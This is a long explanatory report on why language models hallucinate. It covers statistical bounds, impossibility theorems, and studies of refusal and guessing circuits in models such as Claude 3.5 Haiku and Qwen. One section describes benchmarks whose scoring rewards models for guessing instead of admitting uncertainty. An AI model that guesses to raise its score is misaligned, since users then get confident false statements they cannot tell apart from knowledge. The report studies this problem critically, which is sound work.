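The classifier can learn to recognise some errors, such as misspellings, even in statements it has never seen. A model can tell that "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is not, because the same spellings recur throughout its corpus. This also lets it spell correctly in sentences nobody has written before. The classifier's error rate *m* is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect misspellings.

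Birthdays have no such pattern, so *m* stays high for everyone whose date is missing. Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary, unlike systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. Their argument gives no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

Some facts fall between the two. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict a lunch that its training data never mentions. Kalai and Vempala note that models might hallucinate less in a world where many people ate this predictably.

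A model can also learn an arbitrary fact if it appears often enough. No rule links France to Paris, but the corpus repeats every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound no longer implies any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Details from meeting notes or from an obituary in one newspaper are at the other extreme, because they may appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what, where and when are unique, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half its statements of that kind.

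A larger corpus repeats known facts more often, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and a great many are rare, and the share that appears once can stay roughly constant as the data grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which makes repetition rarer.

Invented references don't fit the theory well. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few references should appear only once. The singleton bound therefore predicts few errors, yet older models often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their explanation fits the Stanford retest, where invented references nearly disappeared, since better models can store titles more reliably. But the retest doesn't isolate this cause,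 because the newer models also had different post-training and some could probably search the web.

### Errors with other causes

The general theorem applies whatever makes the classifier fail, and Kalai and colleagues describe several causes besides missing facts.

Some models make errors because they can't represent the rule that determines the right answer. Suppose half of all prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other half are the same except that they start with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must use the same probabilities for both. Any increase in accuracy on one prompt reduces accuracy on the other by the same amount, and the model's error rate is 50% however much text it trains on. This result doesn't depend on calibration, because each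 prompt has exactly one right answer and abstaining isn't an option.

Letter counting is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input does not directly show the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepSeek-V3's counting failure came from a poor model, not from missing information.

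A language model can make false statements because the correct answer is too hard to compute. Suppose its training text contains encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption. The decryption rule is definite, but if the encryption is secure, no practical program can apply it without the key. A calibrated model that has to decrypt a new message will therefore be wrong almost every time. With a million possible messages, a random guess would be right about once in a million attempts.

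Real training text contains mistakes, conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, and base models can reproduce them. The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, so real base models will probably make more errors than it predicts. Post-training has reduced some errors of this kind.

A model may also fail on questions unlike its training text. For example, it may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the two weights differ in most such questions in its training text.

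These causes have different remedies. A better design or more reasoning can fix letter-counting errors, and cleaner data can remove a misconception, but none of these can supply a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain.

### Which systems the bound applies to

The singleton bound depends on counting facts correctly. It assumes that each prompt is a separate question, that its answer is independent of all the others, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Suppose a corpus gives someone's birthday twice, once as "born on 4 May" and once as "celebrates her birthday on 4 May". Counting by wording gives two singletons, but the fact appears twice, so it is not a singleton. The bound requires counting by fact, which makes the singleton rate hard to measure for a real corpus such as the web.

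The theorem also applies only to models that are close to calibrated, which mainly means base models, whereas users almost always talk to post-trained models. Calibration here means matching the distribution of real text. A model that answers "I don't know" where real text would give a date departs from that distribution, but it may still accurately estimate its own chance of being right. So when the 2026 version of the paper says that post-trained models should be poorly calibrated, it is not recommending overconfidence.

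Gemini 4 Carbon made few errors on AA-Omniscience because it often declined to answer or answered only in part, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. Kalai and Vempala likewise wrote in 2023 that their own result, despite their paper's title, should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

The singleton bound also doesn't apply to a system that looks facts up, because the system's answers don't depend only on what it retains from training. The general inequality between err and *m* still holds, but a good source makes *m* small. If the search finds nothing, the system must again either guess or abstain.

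Calibration may matter less than these papers suggest. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They used Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no prompts, and defined innovation as the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. They show that a model with substantial innovation hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

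Suppose that at most K plausible statements are true, that far more are false, and that the corpus gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. If U is the set of unseen statements, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So on average, at least 1 − K/|U| of the unseen statements a model makes are false. For the birthday of someone absent from the corpus, that share is 364/365. A model that always answers 3 July does no better on average than one that guesses dates at random. More training text doesn't weaken this result as long as the model keeps making statements it has never seen.

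Das and Srivastava's result relies heavily on assuming that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when a model learns a general rule. A model that has learned to add can output a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data, and one that has learned to spell can write new sentences without spelling mistakes. But the assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, where a model without another source can avoid false statements only by repeating what it has seen or abstaining.

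## Can hallucination be eliminated in principle?

A program that never hallucinates is easy to write. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database contains no mistakes, the program never makes a false statement.

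The program avoids errors by giving up breadth. It can't draft a letter, find a bug or answer a question that its programmers did not anticipate. Kalai and colleagues use the program to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, while other researchers have argued that it is inevitable for all language models. Those researchers' arguments establish different things, and some rely on a definition of "hallucination" that is far from the ordinary one.

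### The diagonal argument

The best-known argument comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It adapts a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues treat a trained model as a function that accepts any text, always finishes and returns one text. They treat the truth as another function, *f*, which gives exactly one correct output for every input. The argument has four steps:

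1. List the models. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of its training gets a separate place on the list.
2. List all possible inputs, for example from shortest to longest.
3. Run model 1 on input 1, model 2 on input 2, and so on.
4. Define the correct output for each input as something other than what the model with the same number returned.

Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If we instead define the correct output for input *n* to differ from the outputs of all the models from 1 to *n*, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The table shows both definitions for three models whose outputs are numbers.

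| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Truth that defeats each model once | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Truth that defeats each model infinitely often | 5 | 8 | 6 |

In the fourth row, each number is one more than the output on the diagonal (4, 7 and 3). In the last row, the number for the *n*th input is one more than the largest output of models 1 to *n* on that input. If the last row is the truth, model 1 is wrong on every input, model 2 on every input from the second onwards, and model 3 from the third onwards.

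More training doesn't help, because the list already includes every stage of training. But the argument only works if a program can produce the list. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing language models. No program can list every computable function that always finishes, so for computable models in general they prove only that each model gets some truth wrong, and that truth may differ from model to model.

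### What "hallucination" means in the theorem

Under the theorem's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one input. The wrong output need not be plausible or confident, and the input could be a million characters of gibberish. Read literally, the definition also counts "I don't know" as an error wherever *f* gives a different output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they apply the argument to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data.

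The theorem therefore rules out a model that is correct on every possible input under every possible truth. It gives no error rate, and it does not show that a model must be wrong about the world as it is. For example, the program with the database and the calculator returns 11 for 3 + 8, and the diagonal argument can make that answer wrong by using a truth in which 3 + 8 equals something else.

Xu and colleagues prove that no single training procedure can learn every possible ground truth. They conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion needs the further premise that the ground truths a model fails to learn include the one its users care about, since users need the model to get only that one right.

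They partly establish the premise by listing problems that are too hard for existing models. One is to write every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are 1,024 such strings for *n* = 10 and more than a million billion for *n* = 50, so a model with a realistic running time can't write them all. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No fast program can do this in every case if, as most computer scientists believe, some problems take much longer to solve than their solutions take to check.

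People do ask questions like these, and a model that always answers them will sometimes be wrong. But a model can reply that the task is too large, which isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Xu and colleagues also exempt systems that receive information about the truth from outside sources, such as a database or search engine, though they doubt that such aids can cover every real task.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

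In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by showing that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, since that program would itself be a model that makes no errors.

They object that the number of failing inputs doesn't determine how often a model fails. Suppose half of all questions are input 1, a quarter are input 2, an eighth are input 3, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the rest fails on infinitely many inputs, but only about one question in a million is one of those inputs.

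Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model's output is unacceptable when someone draws a question at random from a given distribution. Their theorem states that a certain training procedure can make this probability as small as one likes, whatever the truth and whatever the distribution. It can do so with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, because an unlucky sample of training data remains possible. The theorem has three conditions:

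- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples. The number needed depends on the distribution, and nobody can fix it in advance without knowing a limit on how common long questions are.

The truth also has to stay the same over time, whereas real models face new people and events.

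The procedure in the proof, which Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer, is a lookup table. It stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank reply to any other question. Their definition counts a blank reply as a hallucination unless a blank is acceptable, but this report's definition does not, because a blank reply states nothing false. The Rote Memorizer therefore closely resembles the program that Kalai and colleagues describe, except that it stores so many questions that it almost never returns a blank.

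This takes an impractical amount of data. Suppose questions use 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. By the formula in the proof, getting the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence would take about 10³⁴ examples. A better procedure can't avoid exponential growth in the data needed in the worst case, where questions and answers have no pattern. Suzuki and colleagues stress that real language has patterns, so practical models need far less data, but they don't prove how much less. Their theorem is a good answer to the claim that the diagonal argument explains the errors people actually see, but it isn't evidence that developers can make those errors negligible.

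A model can have a negligible average error rate and still have a high error rate for a small group of users. If people with a very rare disease ask one question in 10,000, the average would have to be below one in a million to guarantee them an error rate below 1%. The Rote Memorizer is especially bad for such users, because in the proof its average is low as long as it answers common questions correctly, even if it gets the longest and rarest ones wrong.

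Suzuki and colleagues defend using averages by pointing to information theory, where engineers accept data compression methods that fail with a tiny probability. They acknowledge that the right standard depends on the application. The comparison is weakest when the failures affect the same people every time.

### The hallucination-control theorem

A model's knowledge may be spread across many internal parts, and Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks what can go wrong when the model combines them. He pictures the process as an auction in which the parts compete to influence the answer. Four properties would make the result ideal:

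- **Truthful reporting:** each part reports what it actually holds.
- **Conservation of information:** the answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- **Participation:** every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can always have all four. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, under which a truthful and efficient auction can't in general also balance its budget. In the current version of the paper, the conflict arises only when the parts contest a relevant fact that they all hold.

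He also studies parts that report probabilities, which conflict when they disagree about the token that came next. Suppose two parts give that token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. The parts have an average loss of 1.20 (using natural logarithms), but the combined forecast has a loss of 0.69. By this measure, the combined forecast favors the token more than the parts did on average. If both parts had given it 0.5, the two losses would have been equal.

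For a transformer, Karpowicz finds a gap of this kind even without disagreement. But the analyst can change the size of the gap by dividing the network into parts differently, without changing the model's output, so the gap can't show whether the output is true.

Karpowicz says explicitly that the theorem doesn't prove that an answer must be false. He uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. In his example, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model has information about the subject of the talks, a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. It could make up a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second answer as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it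 contains nothing false and uses all the information the model has.

The theorem is therefore better evidence that goals conflict than that falsehoods are unavoidable. Karpowicz leaves empirical tests to later work, so it is unknown how often the goals conflict in real models. He also proves that if a system has an agreed body of evidence, a program can, under certain conditions, check whether an answer stays within what that evidence implies. A supported answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

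### Language generation in the limit

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed another way to study the question, which they called language generation in the limit. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which can be thought of as the set of all valid statements. An algorithm is given a collection of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string from the target that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. It gets no feedback on whether its output was correct. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are correct.

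Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the first two examples are 12 and 30. The target could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. The algorithm can output 36 without identifying the target, because 36 belongs to all four.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed whenever the collection is countable, meaning that one can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes any collection of languages that computer programs can define, because one can number the programs. Their algorithm could end up producing only a vanishing share of the target, a loss of breadth like that of the lookup table. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers half of the target in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

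In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm make infinitely many errors but limited their rate, the long-run share of steps with a wrong output. They proved that a higher permitted rate makes more collections generable. For every rate above 0%, up to and including 100%, there is a collection for which some algorithm can stay within that rate but none can guarantee a lower one.

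Allowing an algorithm to err infinitely often helps it even if its error rate must be zero in the limit. To prove this, Panigrahi and colleagues use a tree in which every node has two branches. The first node holds one string, and every other node holds one more than the node above it. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path. When the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm knows that the node's other strings are valid and can output those. Once those strings run out, the algorithm has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can take the other one.

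The algorithm therefore makes one error per node, but the nodes keep getting larger. After 100 nodes it has made 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. After 1,000 nodes its error rate is about 0.2%. The rate keeps falling towards zero, although the algorithm never stops making errors.

For some collections, no algorithm can guarantee even one correct output. If the candidates are all infinite sets of whole numbers, the adversary can always reveal a number one larger than any that either side has produced. If the algorithm outputs 50, every later example is at least 51, so 50 is never in the target, and the same is true of every other output. As in the diagonal argument, the adversary builds the target to exclude the algorithm's answers.

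These results show a minimum hallucination rate only for uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to fit in even an infinite list. Such a collection must include languages that no program can define, so it is unclear whether the hierarchy corresponds to anything a real model has to learn. The setting also differs from a chatbot's, because the algorithm can choose what to output but can't abstain, whereas a chatbot has to respond to the user's question but can decline to answer it.

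### Does the transformer's design make hallucination unavoidable?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, offer a philosophical argument instead of a theorem. They draw on Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through their involvement in a world, where they live in time, have moods and care about what happens. They argue that a transformer relates tokens only to other tokens, so it can produce coherent text, but nothing in its design prevents that text from being false.

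In their main example, a user claims that Aristotle learned from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may answer as if the claim were true, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov also present GPT-4's continuations of seven prompts. In one, GPT-4 was told that a flashlight was in a drawer and its batteries were on a shelf, but it wrote that the flashlight was on the shelf. In another, a man without an umbrella reached for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain.

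They predict that errors will cluster where a sentence depends on time, mood, the use of objects or a historical setting. Seven outputs from one old model, one per prompt, don't test this prediction. A proper test would compare error rates on prompts that depend on these things with error rates on equally difficult prompts that don't.

The stronger claim, that the architecture makes hallucination unavoidable, fits the later evidence poorly. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that newer models are less likely to make the Aristotle error. Many old flaws had faded in the Stanford retest, even though most language models are still transformers. DeepSeek-R1 also avoids DeepSeek-V3's letter-counting error, though both are transformers.

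Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that such progress comes from "scaffolding", such as search, reasoning prompts and further training, which hides the limit without removing it. Their claim is hard to refute, because any error that disappears can count as hidden. It also groups search with further training, despite an important difference between them. A search engine is separate from the model, but further training changes the model's own weights, so the improved behaviour is as much a part of the network as the old errors were.

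Ackermann and Emanuilov also state that the architecture gives a model no way to abstain because it must always produce another token. But a model can abstain by producing the tokens "I don't know", and Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience came partly from abstaining. Even if they are right that models lack human understanding, that would not settle which false statements a model makes, or whether it has to make any.

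### Which sense of "inevitable" each result supports

No system can answer every possible question correctly, so one that must always answer will be wrong on some possible question. But a system can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. The table lists the claims separately and includes the singleton bound for comparison.

| Argument | What is unavoidable | When it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
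| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | A minimum rate of false statements about arbitrary facts | The model is poorly calibrated, for example because it abstains, or it can look the facts up |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | An error on some input under some possible truth | The model abstains on everything it hasn't seen, or gets outside information |
| Hallucination control (Karpowicz) | The loss of at least one of four desirable properties | The model's parts do not contest the same facts |
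| Generation in the limit (Panigrahi and colleagues) | A minimum error rate for some uncountable collections | The collection is countable |
| Lack of human grounding (Ackermann and Emanuilov) | Nothing proven | |

Suzuki and colleagues show that the error in the second row can be arbitrarily rare on average, though they do not remove it. The singleton bound is the only one of the five arguments that gives an error rate for ordinary facts such as birthdays.

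## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure makes few false statements, but on most tests it scores lower than a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues think this explains why hallucinations persist after post-training. Human ratings and the text that models learn from may also encourage guessing. Researchers have studied the internals of models to find out what makes them answer or decline, and whether anything there distinguishes a guess from a known fact.

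### Why guessing raises a test score

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model knows the answers to 60 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore earns higher accuracy. Abstaining would score higher, by 60 to 28, if wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience.

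Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question with this kind of scoring. An abstention always scores 0. Some answer would earn the point, so at least one possible answer has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance is. For example, guessing 3,650 unknown birthdays earns about ten points and produces about 3,640 false statements. The result also applies to models that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

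Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 to see how common such scoring is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the others were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention may score lower than a hallucination, because replies that don't help the user solve the problem get 3 or 4 points under its grading instructions, while fair replies with flaws such as factual errors get 5 or 6.

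Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests do give credit for saying "I don't know". In one test of social bias, for example, a question mentions two people fleeing a bombing and asks which of them planted the bomb, and the right answer is that one can't know. The survey also predates AA-Omniscience. But it covered the tests that developers advertise. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, included results for several of them.

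In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a comparison that shows how the scoring affects two real models. Both took SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| OpenAI model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

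o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It answered about twice as many questions, which produced two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones for every 100 questions on the test. The models differ in more than how often they guess, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. It does show that a model's accuracy score is a poor guide to how many false statements it makes.

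### How far do test scores shape models?

The proof and the survey show that common tests reward guessing, but not that this reward caused today's models to guess. The 2025 paper claims only that optimising models for such tests "may" foster hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In 2026 they went further, writing that developers effectively optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when choosing data and algorithms. Kalai and colleagues support this claim about industry practice by argument and did not measure the effect on training.

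Scoring could lead directly to guessing if developers use the same right-or-wrong scores as a reward in post-training. Suppose a model sometimes abstains on a hard question and sometimes guesses, with a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training makes guessing more frequent. Scoring could also have an indirect effect, because developers who build several versions of a model and release the one with the highest accuracy will tend to release one that guesses, even if no step in training rewarded guessing.

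An experiment by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the indirect effect. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their own two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question on 60% of runs and one particular wrong answer on the other 40%. If the model answers only when two runs agree, its error rate falls from 40% to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Its accuracy also falls, from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this check.

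This makes guessing harder to fix than most unwanted behaviors. Kalai and colleagues contrast it with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply, which a developer can correct with a single test because dropping the word hardly affects other scores. Teaching a model to abstain, however, lowers its score on every test that counts only right answers.

However, developers can evidently accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer wrong answers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which often declines or answers only in part. The SimpleQA experiment used finished models, so it can't show how much scoring had shaped their training. To test the theory directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether wrong answers are penalized, and compare how often they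 guess.

### Human ratings and imitation

*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre HZI, attributes guessing to post-training on human ratings, which rewards replies that sound helpful and confident even when "I don't know" would be more accurate. A rater could miss an invented microbe species, for example, because microbe names follow a rigid international format and a made-up one looks right at a glance.

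This explanation of training is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of how people rate confident answers. Some evidence also points the other way, since Kalai and colleagues list training on human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The two claims are compatible if raters recognise a conspiracy theory and mark it down but can't tell that an obscure date is wrong.

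Models may also guess because they imitate their pretraining text, which contains few admissions of ignorance. Encyclopedia editors leave out a birthday they can't find, and people who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply.

The sample conversations used in post-training can also encourage guessing. If they contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, they train it to give answers it has no basis for. In a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues cite, training on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate but later raised it. One would expect the later rise if models learn to guess in this way, though other explanations are possible.

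### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single artificial neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, which makes the network hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the copy to trace which features strengthen or weaken others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

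One prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model correctly answered basketball. When the prompt named Michael Batkin, whom the model didn't recognise, it declined to answer. The tracing suggested the following mechanism:

1. Features that mark the text as an assistant's reply activate a group of "can't answer" features. This happens by default, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
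3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name one. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the "known" features.

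| Question about | Normal reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activated | A hallucination |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Strongly suppressed | Declines |

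The changes in the last two rows are the most informative because one turns an honest refusal into a hallucination and the other turns a hallucination into a refusal. The "known" features were active on the Karpathy question, but more weakly than on the Jordan question. The model's internal activity therefore differed between a fact it had and a guess, but the weaker activity was still enough to suppress the refusal.

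Familiarity is a reasonable shortcut, since a model usually has more facts about a person whose name appears often in its training text. It is least reliable for people and subjects that the model knows only in part. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, but one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

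The evidence for this mechanism has several gaps. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features' activity by large amounts relative to its normal level, and some changes had no effect. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases. The study shows that familiarity can cause a hallucination in one model, but it does not measure what share of hallucinations familiarity causes.

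### Other models have different defaults

In *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, Ferrando et al. (2024) identified internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. A direction is a particular pattern of change in the numbers that make up the model's internal state. Changing the state along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew.

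A later study found that refusing is not the default in every model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 784 factual questions. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events that happened after that text ended.

All three models answered 30–32% of the questions correctly, but they differed widely in how often they declined the rest. Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't get right, Qwen declined 37%, and Gemma was in between. Qwen declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. When Kazei asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

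Nearly every question about later events named a year, so Kazei infers that Qwen declines because of the date rather than uncertainty. Answering therefore appears to be Qwen's default, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude declines by default. Llama behaves more like Claude. Its developers had added a post-training stage in which they collected questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and generated refusals for them. The published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no such stage.

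Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. This supports the view that post-training strongly influences guessing, though the three models also differ in design and data. They are also much smaller than leading commercial models, and Kazei used Qwen itself to grade all the answers. A second grader with web search agreed substantially with Qwen's grades but was stricter.

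Kazei also tried to turn guesses into refusals. He found a direction in Qwen's internal state that separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then pushed the state along it toward refusal just before the model wrote its first token. When the push was slightly smaller in magnitude than the state itself, 29 of 30 replies that had been wrong opened with a typical refusal word, such as the "As" of "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only nine of the 30 ended as refusals. In most of the others, the model went on to give an answer anyway.

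Pushing the other way turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 28 of 30 correct answers stayed correct. The direction seems to control how a reply begins, not which facts the model can produce. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by forcing the model to start with the usual opening words. A cautious opening is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the reply will be cautious.

### Can a model's own signals reveal a guess?

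The simplest signal is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens it writes. In Kazei's tests of Qwen, this averaged about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. One reason for the overlap is that token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. Once a model has written the first part of a name, the remaining tokens may be almost certain even if the name is wrong. A correct answer can also have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

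Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed the problem of wording in *Nature* in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups replies that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each group, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

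If all the replies mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If nine of ten replies give one date and the tenth gives another, *H* is 0.33. The three different answers for Kalai's birthday give *H* = ln 3, or about 1.10. A high value suggests the model has no settled answer and is guessing. The two-answer check on SimpleQA is a crude version of the same idea.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree in meaning, so it misses many systematic errors. A model that repeats the same misconception on every run has an entropy of 0. Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct, if the question has several right answers. For example, a model asked to name one paper by a prolific author might name a different real paper each time. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each question, because the model has to answer it several times.

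An approach that takes less computation is to read the model's internal state before it answers. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the answer will be right. Kazei notes that earlier studies reported accuracies of 80–90%, but he warns that a probe may only be detecting that a question is hard. For example, an older model is likely to get a question that mentions a recent year wrong, and this can be predicted from the question alone. He therefore compared each probe with classifiers that were given the question's text and labels such as its subject, but not the model's state.

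On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for Llama beat the best of these classifiers by about 25 percentage points, while the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat it by only 4. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage was still only about 6 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, more than Llama's 3 billion. Most of the Llama probe's advantage remained when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions without retraining it. Llama's state thus contains information about whether its answer will be right, and its extra stage of post-training is one possible reason. But the probe's success doesn't show that this information affects whether Llama answers.

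Researchers disagree on whether hallucinations produce a distinctive signal inside a model. Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen and found one that was closely tied to the opening words of refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. In his account, wrong answers come from the ordinary answering process when the model lacks a fact. *HalluSAE* (2026) links particular features to particular kinds of error, such as replacing one number or name with another. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different sets of features and a model could have signals for specific errors without a general one. Such a feature is useful as a warning only if it is usually inactive when the answer is correct.

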